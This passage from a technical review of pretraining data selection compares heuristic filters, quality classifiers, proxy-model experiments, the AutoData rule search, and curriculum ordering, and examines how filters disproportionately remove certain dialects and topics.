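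The evidence for any single filter is weaker than the procedure suggests. The 16 candidates scored between 42.03% and 42.93%. Removing pages whose lines averaged under 56 characters scored 42.12%, and a variant that removed half as many tokens scored 42.93%, the best of all. The same kind of variant with a 40-character limit scored 42.03%, the worst. These reversals look like noise. The evidence for the three filters together is stronger, since they also improved results in longer runs of 350 billion tokens.

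Every model in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so a filter was not penalised for removing text. One candidate removed 57% of all tokens and still scored 42.58%, in the middle of the range. The amount removed matters only to a team that is short of text. Penedo and colleagues used their judgement to take it into account when they rejected a rule from C4, the early web dataset, that deletes lines without closing punctuation. The rule had given the largest gain of any single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, but it removed around 30% of tokens.

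### What current pipelines keep

FineWeb kept C4's other rules, which removed about 7% of tokens. It also kept the Gopher rules with their original cutoffs. Besides setting a minimum and maximum length, these rules require at least two very common words, such as "the" or "of", and limit symbols, bullet points and repetition.

Open pipelines still use such rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filters that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion based on length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language. *FLUX* (2026) keeps the Gopher rules and adds a step that deletes boilerplate lines. If that step deletes more than 5% of a page's tokens, the pipeline rejects the whole page.

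After removing duplicates, the Olmo developers divided the web pages into 24 topics and ranked each topic's pages by a quality classifier's score. They then replaced their earlier single cutoff with a rule that set how many times each page would appear. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. When they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, repeating the top 5% and filling the rest with single copies worked better than taking the top quarter once. Repetition leaves room for fewer distinct pages, and the developers capped it at seven copies.

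NVIDIA has partly dropped the hand-written rules. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found that these rules and a perplexity filter removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier rated as high quality. In tests on 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, exempting the highly rated pages from the filters raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 54.1 to 57.5. The average on the other tasks fell from 60.9 to 60.6. *Nemotron-H* (2025) follows the same policy, applying the filters only to the lower three of five quality levels.

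Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, question whether large models need filtering at all. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. With enough passes over the data, models of 330 million parameters or more predicted clean text better after training on the whole sample than on any filtered version. For a model of 15 million parameters, training on the whole sample showed no sign of becoming better than training on four of the five filtered versions.

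Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would beat filtering with a standard set of rules at around 10³⁰ computing operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. A team with enough compute to train on only a twentieth of its pages is far below that level and should still filter. But the best cutoff depends on the compute budget, so a team that inherits strict cutoffs from a smaller project should test looser ones.

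### Why ranking on correlated scores narrows the data

Correlated scores can dominate a ranking that adds several scores together, as the eight readability formulas would. Suppose a rule adds four standardised scores with equal weights. Three of them, say depth, educational value and difficulty, correlate with each other at 0.9, and the fourth, clarity, is independent. The variance of the total is 4 + 6 × 0.9 = 9.4. The correlation of the total with each score is then

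- depth, educational value or difficulty: (1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / √9.4 = 0.91
- clarity: 1 / √9.4 = 0.33

So the top of the ranking consists mostly of deep, difficult, educational pages, and clarity has little influence despite its equal weight.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning from the Best, Differently* that selecting text by such rankings can work worse than selecting it at random. They had a language model rate documents on 11 qualities and selected text by the resulting scores. When they trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, those trained on the very highest-scoring text did worst, and those trained on samples from a wider range of scores did better. The highest-scoring documents were also more alike, as measured by the distance between their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

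Their remedy uses principal component analysis, which replaces correlated scores with uncorrelated combinations of them. He and colleagues took the top documents on each of the first four combinations, with an equal share of the budget for each. The four selections overlapped by only about 2%. These are the average accuracies over five benchmarks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them:

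| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top documents by the average of the four combinations | 60.0% |
| Random sample from a wider range of that ranking | 62.3% |
| Random sample of the whole pool | 63.2% |
| Top documents on each combination separately | 66.3% |

Ranking by average score did worse than random selection, which is a reason to test any composite score before sorting by it. The size of the new method's advantage is less certain. The paper reports a different average, 65.6%, for the same four-combination setting elsewhere, so differences under a point mean little. The combinations are also hard to interpret, and the mathematics does not determine which end of each is the good one, so someone should read pages from both ends before selecting text.

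Even with uncorrelated scores, a rule that judges pages one at a time can't detect near-duplicates. If the best page in the pool has a close copy, both get top scores, though the second adds almost nothing. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a group of recent methods that score the selected set as a whole for this reason. With these methods, the team can no longer find the best subset by sorting pages. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* notes that the amount of computation required has kept most developers from combining quality and diversity in this way for trillions of tokens. Removing near-duplicates and then ranking within topics is an approximation that takes less computation.

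### What rules remove by accident

Low-scoring text often comes from particular people and subjects. Lucy and colleagues studied this with 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They extracted each site's topic, location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation from that page, then applied the Gopher rules to another page from the same site.

| | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
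|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellor, 16% | Jewellery designer, 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

Some of the heavily filtered pages were lists of product names or specifications, perhaps because the originals relied on pictures. Such lists contain few of the common words that the Gopher rules require. Dropping them may well be right, but the same rules remove illustrators' pages at more than twice the rate of psychotherapists'. The gap between regions is much smaller and could partly reflect different mixes of topics. Lucy and colleagues also found that language filters can discard English text from non-English-speaking countries because they treat each page as being in one language.

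A word filter can remove a larger share of a dialect's text than of the dataset as a whole. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "He be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for it in 12 training datasets. They compared C4 with a version made without its block list, which removes any page containing a listed offensive word. The list cut the number of pages labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole dataset shrank by about 8%. The paper cites Dodge and colleagues (2021), who also found that the list disproportionately removes such text.

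However, the labels are unreliable. Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 pages they checked, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 37% therefore applies to pages that a classifier labeled as the dialect, and the share of genuine examples lost could be higher or lower.

Selecting for educational value has a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting informal writing, and the difference was somewhat larger for African American writing. Its perplexity was 2.3 times as high on a set of African American tweets (575 compared with 247) and about twice as high on tweets by white users (192 compared with 99).

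The text used to train a filter also affects what it selects. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit tend to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. A perplexity filter has the same weakness if its language model was trained on such text.

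### Comparing kept and dropped text by group

Before training, the team can measure these effects by comparing how much of each group its rule keeps. The groups might be topics, regions, dialects or registers such as forum posts and song lyrics. A group's *keep rate* is the number of its pages kept divided by the number in the pool, and

share after selection = share before × (group's keep rate / overall keep rate)

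In C4, the block list kept 92% of all pages but 63% of those labelled as African American Language, whose share therefore fell from 0.113% to 0.077%.

A random sample is enough for common groups. If the team samples a million pages, a group that makes up 1% of the pool will supply 10,000. If the rule keeps 5% of those, the team can estimate the group's keep rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. A dialect that makes up 0.01% of the pool would supply only 100 pages, about five of them kept, which is too few for a useful estimate. For a group that rare, the team should search the whole pool with an automatic classifier and have people who know the dialect check a sample of the labels.

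A group may have a low keep rate because it contains more spam or duplicates, so a low rate doesn't prove that the rule is at fault. The team should compare pages of similar topic and length, and run each filter separately to find which one causes the gap. Then somebody should read 50 kept and 50 dropped pages from the group without knowing which are which. If the dropped pages are just as good, the team can loosen that filter for the group or rank the group's pages only against each other.

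## Testing a selection rule on small models

A rule can keep a fair share of every group and still give a worse model than pages picked at random. Training the full-size model twice to find out would usually cost too much. Teams therefore test rules on *proxy models*, small models that they train cheaply to predict how a selection would serve a large one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the training budget in tokens. A budget in pages would give more text to a rule that prefers long pages.
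2. Draw that many tokens at random from the text the rule selected, and the same number from the whole pool.
3. Train the same small model on each sample several times, with different random seeds. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the text.
4. Measure each model's *held-out loss*, which is how badly it predicts text kept out of training, and its accuracy on *downstream tasks* such as exam questions.
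5. Repeat the comparison with a larger model to see whether the difference survives.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND computing operations. At 100 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 million parameters needs 15 billion tokens and about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly 2% of the operations needed for a model with a billion parameters. At the training speed that Zhang and colleagues reported, one such run would take about 38 hours on an A100. Three runs on text selected by the rule and three on a random sample would take about 230 hours in total.

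The repeats matter because models trained the same way can score differently by chance. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that the standard deviation between runs of a billion-parameter model on the same dataset could reach 2 percentage points. With that much noise, the measured difference between two equally good datasets would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points with one run each and 1.6 points with three. Even with three runs, a one-point gain would be weak evidence that one dataset is better.

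### How often small models pick the better dataset

Magnusson and colleagues tested how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better billion-parameter model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, with three seeds each. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Many of those datasets came from quite different sources or filters. Two cutoffs on the same feature give more similar data, so small models would probably predict the better cutoff less reliably.

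Accuracy is often a poor measure for small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that their benchmark scores are noisy or no better than guessing, and that loss on generic text correlates poorly with downstream performance. If better data raises a model's probability for the right answer from 10% to 20%, but a wrong answer stays at 50%, accuracy doesn't change. Magnusson and colleagues tried using the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. This raised the share of correct choices between training datasets from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

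The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights, can also reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original won at one common learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

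change in held-out loss ≈ −η a + ½ η² b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training step points in the direction that lowers held-out loss, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 60, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 20. Dataset A lowers the loss more at η = 0.001 (0.00097 compared with 0.00079), but dataset B lowers it more at η = 0.02 (0.012 compared with 0.008).

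Wang and colleagues recommend training small proxy models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models and individually tuned large ones was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used low ones. The largest models tested had about a billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't cover models as large as current commercial ones. A low learning rate also makes the choice of held-out text matter more, because the first term mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the held-out text.

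Proxies can also help choose individual documents, by estimating how much each one would improve performance on a task. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used proxies of different sizes to select text in this way for a model with 760 million parameters. Training on the selected text worked better than training on random text with every proxy, and the advantage didn't shrink until the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

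### AutoData's search for a rule

Meng and colleagues built AutoData, a system that automates the whole cycle of writing and testing rules. It selects text from ClimbMix, a web dataset of 400 billion tokens that NVIDIA had already filtered and rebalanced. It uses the features already described, plus a language model's counts of factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps in a subset of about 4.5 million documents.

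In each round, an *agent*, here a language model that writes and runs code, reads a summary of earlier rules and their scores, then writes a new rule as a program. The system draws 880,000 documents at random from those the program selects and trains four models with 125 million parameters, each on about 0.42 billion tokens. The agent then receives the models' average score. A round takes about ten minutes on four H100 processors.

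Meng and colleagues ran two sets of searches, each with 200 rounds for each of three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro). One set minimised held-out loss in bits per byte, and the other maximised CORE, the average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0. Together, the searches covered 1,200 rules and took about 800 processor-hours.

The four models in a round were trained on the same 880,000 documents and differed only in their training seed. This makes small differences easier to see, but it doesn't capture how results vary with which documents the system drew. FineWeb changed the sample between runs, which is safer for judging a rule rather than one particular sample.

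#### The rule, step by step

GPT-5.5 wrote the best rule for held-out loss, in round 93.

The rule fills a third of the budget with a random backbone of 4.8 million documents. It then draws another 28.7 million at random as candidates, three for each remaining place. It does not examine the other 94% of the pool.

**Score.** Each candidate gets

score = d + p × (d + 1)/2 + l + r

The term d is high when the word sequences are varied, and p is high when perplexity is low. Both lie between −1 and 1. The term l is 0 for a document of typical length, and r is 0 for a document with a typical number of characters per token. Both l and r fall towards −1 for outliers in either direction.

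The factor (d + 1)/2 gives low perplexity more weight when diversity is higher. Suppose an article and a cookie notice are equally predictable, with p = 0.8. If the article has d = 0.6 and the notice has d = −0.9, perplexity adds 0.64 to the article's score but only 0.04 to the notice's. A weighted sum would reward both equally for being predictable.

**Centring within topic and format.** The rule subtracts part of the average score of each combination of topic and format:

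new score = score − ½ × n/(n + m) × average score

The combination has n candidates, and m is the median number across all combinations. If a type of page has nine times the median number of candidates and an average score of 0.8, each of its pages has its score reduced by 0.36. Scores for rare types change less because their averages are less reliable. Good pages are therefore ranked partly against others of their type, although a high-scoring type keeps at least half of its advantage.

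**Noisy choice among three.** The rule puts the candidates into groups of three, adds random noise to their scores and keeps the highest in each group. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes a candidate's chance of winning

e^(its score) / (sum of e^score over the three)

Documents with scores of 1, 0 and −1 have a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being selected. The rule selects better documents more often but still takes some poor ones.

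The other winning rules also stayed close to a random sample. The best rule for CORE filled half its budget at random, and Gemini's best rule for held-out loss filled 85% of its budget that way. The three agents wrote 600 rules to reduce held-out loss, and at most 12% of any agent's rules simply took the highest-scoring documents in the pool.

### How small the gains were

Meng and colleagues tested the best rule from each of the two kinds of search at five sizes, against random selection and three established methods. The established methods were the DCLM classifier, which scores text quality; selecting text from a middle band of perplexity; and RegMix, which predicts the best mixture of topics from 128 trial mixtures. The first table shows held-out loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

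| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | **0.7055** |
| AutoData, tuned on loss | **0.9475** | **0.8473** | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| AutoData, tuned on CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | **0.7791** | **0.7334** | 0.7064 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| Perplexity band | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
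| DCLM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |

At 125 million parameters, the rule tuned on loss beat random selection by 0.0009 bits per byte, or about 0.1%. Moving to the next model size lowered the loss more than 100 times as much. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection had the lowest loss, though its lead of about 0.001 was no larger than the variation between its own runs.

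AutoData's lead over random selection at all four smaller sizes also depends on switching between two rules. The rule tuned on loss was best at the two smallest sizes, and the rule tuned on CORE was best at the next two. At 897 million parameters, the rule tuned on loss was slightly worse than random selection. A team that had to choose one rule after the small test would not have seen an improvement at every size.

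On CORE, where higher is better, the pattern was less regular:

| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.104 | 0.140 | **0.205** | 0.236 | 0.261 |
| AutoData, tuned on loss | 0.104 | **0.157** | 0.196 | 0.237 | 0.265 |
| AutoData, tuned on CORE | **0.114** | 0.143 | 0.201 | **0.239** | **0.273** |
| RegMix | 0.100 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.232 | 0.257 |
| Perplexity band | 0.093 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.228 | 0.254 |
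| DCLM classifier | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.201 | 0.225 | 0.247 |

The rule's CORE score varied by about 0.013 between runs, so its gain of 0.012 at the largest size may be noise, even though it looks more useful than the differences in loss. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the CORE gains was statistically significant.

A search also tends to overstate its best result, because it keeps whichever rule happened to score well. In a separate comparison on the annotated subset, searches limited to one kind of feature found rules between 1.8 and 2.1 standard deviations better than random selection, and a search with all the features reached 1.7. If 20 rules were no better than random selection and their scores varied as much as the baseline's, the best would be expected to score about 1.9 standard deviations better by luck. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that any of these features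 helped, or that the language model's annotations were worth their cost. A team running such a search should retest the best rule on samples that the search never used.

ClimbMix had already been through one selection, so these results don't show that filtering raw web pages is useless. A random sample of ClimbMix is a much stronger baseline than a random sample of Common Crawl. Meng and colleagues report that replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix had cut the time to train a model to a set CORE score by about 27%.

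#### Held-out text from the same pool

The loss figures have another weakness. Meng and colleagues measured loss on a part of ClimbMix that they had set aside, so the test rewarded a model for predicting typical ClimbMix text. Suppose P is the distribution of text in the pool and Q the distribution of the selected text. A model that had learned Q perfectly would have an expected loss on the pool's text of

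H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the unpredictability of the pool, which no selection can change. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, so the best selection by this measure has the same distribution as the pool.

Real models have limited training and never learn Q perfectly, so a slight departure from the pool may still help. But the measure penalises large departures even when they are improvements. If a rule removes every cookie notice, the model gets worse at predicting them, and any notices in the held-out text raise its loss. This may be one reason the winning rules kept so much random text.

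The DCLM classifier's results fit this explanation. At 125 million parameters it had by far the worst loss, yet it matched random selection on CORE. At larger sizes it fell behind random selection on CORE too, so the held-out text can't explain all of its poor performance.

Meng and colleagues followed the advice of *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024) for their perplexity band. That paper had already discussed whether loss on the original data is a sound way to judge a selection. A better test would include held-out text that represents the model's intended use and is chosen independently of the pool. Reporting the loss separately for each type of text would show whether a rule made the model worse at something useful or only at boilerplate.

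### Changing complexity without changing the topic

Even a clear gain over random selection doesn't show that the feature in the rule caused it. A rule that keeps hard-to-read pages also keeps more science and law, so the gain may come more from the subject than from the long sentences.

For *Corpus Complexity Matters in Pretraining Language Models*, Agrawal and Singh (2023) built five training sets of 104 to 120 million tokens from Wikipedia and a collection of books, selecting text partly by Flesch score, and trained a model on each. The model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and books weighted towards hard text had the best average score on eight language tasks, and the model trained on the easiest books had the worst.

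But Wikipedia articles and novels differ in far more than reading difficulty, and hard books usually cover different topics from easy ones. The best mixture also shared the most vocabulary with the test tasks. Agrawal and Singh found a strong correlation between this overlap and performance, so the mixture may have performed best because it contained the words used in those tasks.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, separated complexity from topic by comparing texts with simplified versions of the same texts. They took 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and used the language model Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each paragraph with shorter sentences and more common words. The simplified version had 1.71 billion tokens, and the number of different words fell from 5.23 million to 2.76 million. They removed a paragraph from both versions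 if its rewrite was much too short or too long. They then trained models with 28 to 500 million parameters on each version.

After *fine-tuning*, which is further training on labelled examples of a task, the two versions gave almost the same average score on seven language tasks:

| Training text | 28M | 58M | 79M | 124M | 256M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
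| Simplified | 67.1 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 69.7 | 70.3 | 70.8 |

Models with no pretraining scored between 61.1 and 62.5, so pretraining raised scores by six to nine points, while complexity changed the average by less than one point.

Tests without fine-tuning showed effects in opposite directions:

| Test | Simplified text better at | Original, 256M | Simplified, 256M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 3 of 6 sizes | 72.4 | 72.5 |
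| Further language tests (BLiMP supplement) | 6 of 6 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 1 of 6 | 56.2 | 55.1 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 1 of 6 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| Following what happens to objects (entity tracking) | 2 of 6 | 29.7 | 22.6 |

Simpler text seems to help somewhat with linguistic knowledge, and the original text with facts about the world. But the second effect may not come from complexity, because rewriting can lose information. In one of the paper's examples, the original text includes the phrase "sitting in my office", and the simplified version leaves out the office. Velasco and Roque also used a single seed for all pretraining, so the individual gaps between the two versions are uncertain. On entity tracking, the score for the original text fell from 29.7 to 20.8 when the model grew from 256 to 500 million parameters, a larger change than any difference between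 the two versions.

The study's firmest finding, at least for small models, is that results were nearly equal after fine-tuning. This gives a team little reason to select for long sentences or rare words in themselves. If a readability cutoff improves a proxy, the team should compare it with a random sample that has the same mix of topics and page lengths. If the gain disappears, the rule was filtering by topic indirectly, and selecting by topic directly would be simpler and easier to check.

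### Ordering text instead of dropping it

Text features can also be used to set the order of training text. *Curriculum learning* presents text in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their six features by training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and measuring average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

They tried a strict order and several schedules that divided the text into ten difficulty groups. The linear schedule took equal amounts from each group, from easiest to hardest. The quadratic schedule took more from the harder groups, and the interleaved schedule went through all ten groups ten times. These are some of the best results compared with random order:

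| Feature | Schedule | Gain in accuracy | Training steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression ratio | Interleaved | 2.2% | 42% |
| MTLD | Strict order | 1.8% | 18% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | Quadratic | 1.6% | |
| Number of tokens | Quadratic | 1.1% | 30% |

Ordering the text by fertility mainly saved time. With the linear schedule, the model reached 99.5% of the baseline's best accuracy in 45% fewer steps. Perplexity was the least useful feature. Ordering by it helped early in training, but performance dropped towards the end, probably because the highest-perplexity text contained a lot of noise.

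The largest gain came from using the ordered text only as a warm-up. A model trained on 10 billion tokens ordered by MTLD, then another 10 billion in random order, was 3.5% better than one trained on random order throughout. The second phase continued from the best point of the first, and continuing from the end instead reduced the gain to 2.6%. The MTLD warm-up also improved a 1-billion-parameter model by 2.1% and a 3-billion-parameter model by 2.0%. When the 0.5-billion-parameter model continued to 100 billion tokens, its advantage was about 3.1%.

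Some of these gains come from the choice of texts rather than their order. The quadratic schedule draws about a quarter of its text from the hardest group and less than 1% from the easiest, so it changes the mix of texts as well as their order. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of effect in three other settings where accuracy had peaked before the end of training. In each setting, they trained a new model on only the text used up to the peak, in shuffled order. This model did better than the random baseline but worse than the model trained on the same text in its original order. Leaving out the hardest text therefore accounted for part of the benefit, which is evidence that a cutoff on these features can help when the budget is small.

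Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, give reasons for caution about assuming that small-model results hold for larger models. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, ordering the text by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or verb variety. Ordering the text made training more stable, most clearly in the smallest models, but this benefit had mostly faded by 410 million parameters. Effects on ability were scattered and sometimes negative. Ordering by verb variety raised scores on one type of grammar question by about 9 points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million parameters. Ordering by word frequency lowered scores on another type by about 14 points.

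Elgaar and Amiri used different features from Zhang and colleagues, so their results don't directly contradict the earlier gains. But the results do show that topic can also confound an ordering experiment. Sorting by word frequency put much of the programming material early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. To separate the effect of topic from that of word frequency, a team could keep that sequence of topics and shuffle the texts within each one.

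## Using a trained quality classifier as the measurement

Word frequency, sentence length and MTLD describe how a text is written, but the developer still has to work out which values go with useful text. A *quality classifier* is a small model that learns from judgements about whole documents, given either as examples of good text or as grades. It then gives every document in the pool a single score, which a selection rule can use like any other text feature. The score has no written definition, so a team has to test it to find out what it measures.

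### Two designs: DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

The DCLM classifier comes from DataComp for Language Models, a public test bed for comparing ways to select training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained it to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages, using about 400,000 documents split evenly between the two. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The web pages were a random sample of those that had already passed a set of simple filters. The classifier uses fastText, a very fast program that scores a document based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words it contains.

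Li and colleagues kept the 10% of documents with the highest scores. A team that wants to keep 50 million of its one billion pages needs the top 5%. It can score a random sample of one million pages, find the score that 50,000 of them exceed, and use that as the cutoff for the whole pool.

Penedo and colleagues trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier on grades from Llama 3 70B, a large language model, which scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Under the prompt, a page earned a point for each condition it met, starting with whether it had some basic information on an educational topic. The researchers focused the prompt on school-level teaching to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages.

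They then trained a much smaller scorer to imitate the grades. An existing model computes each page's embedding, and a linear formula turns the embedding into a grade. They trained only the formula, using 410,000 of the graded pages. They then rounded each predicted grade to a whole number and kept pages with a 3 or more. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 processor-hours, and 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%, were kept.

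On the remaining 50,000 graded pages, the scorer reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher. F1 combines precision (the share of kept pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher) and recall (the share of pages graded 3 or higher that the scorer kept). The score therefore measures agreement with Llama, not with a teacher.

Both classifiers improved benchmark scores over the data they started from. Li and colleagues compared several filters by training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on the text each one selected. The table gives the CORE scores, multiplied by 100:

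| Filter added to the simple rules | CORE |
|---|---|
| Top 20% by links from other pages (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Classifier using text embeddings | 27.2 |
| None | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The choice of good examples mattered at least as much as the type of filter. In tests with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the instructions and Reddit explanations as good examples gave a CORE score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia and 37.5 for a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3. Li and colleagues say they could not study variation between runs in enough depth, but gaps of 3.5 points or more are large for this benchmark.

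These results are from 2024 and apply to a pool filtered only with simple rules. In the AutoData tests on ClimbMix, which was already filtered, the same classifier did worse than random selection at most of the sizes tested.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Selecting educational pages raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. The selection had a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb did, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel.

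The two classifiers also differ in which pages they score highly. Su and colleagues ran both on one Common Crawl snapshot and listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages for each. Only 368 domains were on both lists. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, found that training on FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU, ARC and another test of school knowledge, while training on DCLM's selection gave better results on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday reasoning. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better dataset on most of these tests. A team that uses someone else's classifier is therefore also choosing which abilities to favour.

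### What the score ranks

For a classifier trained on two piles, the mathematics shows what a high score means. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the source of good examples, and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the ordinary pool. If the training set contains equal numbers from each, Bayes' rule gives the ideal classifier's score:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x)

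The score rises with the ratio r, so sorting by either gives the same order. Training on unequal numbers of good examples and ordinary web documents would change the scores but not the order. A document can therefore rank highly because it is common among the good examples or because it is rare on the ordinary web.

Take two documents, each typical of many others like it:

| | Recipe | Worked physics problem |
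|---|---|---|
| Frequency among good examples | 8 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Frequency in the pool | 4 in 1,000 | 0.1 in 1,000 |
| Ratio r | 2 | 10 |
| Score s | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The good examples include eight recipes for every physics problem, yet the physics problem gets the higher score.

The selected text also differs from the good examples in its proportions. If the cutoff is a ratio τ and a share Z of the pool passes it, the distribution of the selected text is

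p_selected(x) = p_LQ(x) / Z if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The classifier determines which documents pass, but their proportions also depend on how many of each kind the pool contains. With a cutoff of τ = 1, both kinds pass, and the selection contains 40 recipes for every physics problem. With τ = 5, it contains no recipes. Neither selection has the 8-to-1 proportion of the good examples. *Importance sampling* aims for that proportion instead, by drawing documents from the pool with probability proportional to r.

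Real classifiers only approximate the ideal one. FastText, for instance, cannot distinguish two documents that contain the same words and word pairs. The derivation doesn't apply to FineWeb-Edu, because its scorer estimates the grade Llama would give a page without accounting for how common similar pages are on the web.

### Better task scores, worse prediction of the good examples

Developers often justify these classifiers by saying that they would train on the good examples if they had enough, and that the classifier finds more text like them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Oxford, tested this claim in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They built classifiers from several sets of good examples and used each one to select different top-scoring fractions of RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. They then trained models with 350 million parameters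 on the selected text.

As the cutoff became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose. But for every set of good examples except ARC-Easy itself, the loss on those examples fell at first and then rose, whereas it should have kept falling if the selected text were becoming more like them. For two sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (text on specialised subjects), models trained with the strictest cutoffs predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the whole pool.

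This can happen with the recipes. The good examples contain many of them, but a strict cutoff removes recipes from the training text, so the model predicts them badly. Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As the cutoff became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The classifier in effect filters the good examples too, because the selected text resembles only the ones least like the ordinary web.

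This hidden filtering seems to help with the benchmarks. The top tenth of KnowledgePile was also the closest to ARC-Easy in embedding space. When Nait Saada and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on that tenth, its ARC-Easy score improved, but the same number of tokens from the full set gave no improvement. Importance sampling with OpenOrca as the good examples produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but did worse on the task. When the good examples were ARC-Easy questions, importance sampling did better on the task as well.

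A team should therefore not judge a classifier by how well the resulting model predicts the good examples. Task scores are more useful, but selecting text that is closer to the benchmarks in style and subject may raise those scores without improving the model's wider abilities.

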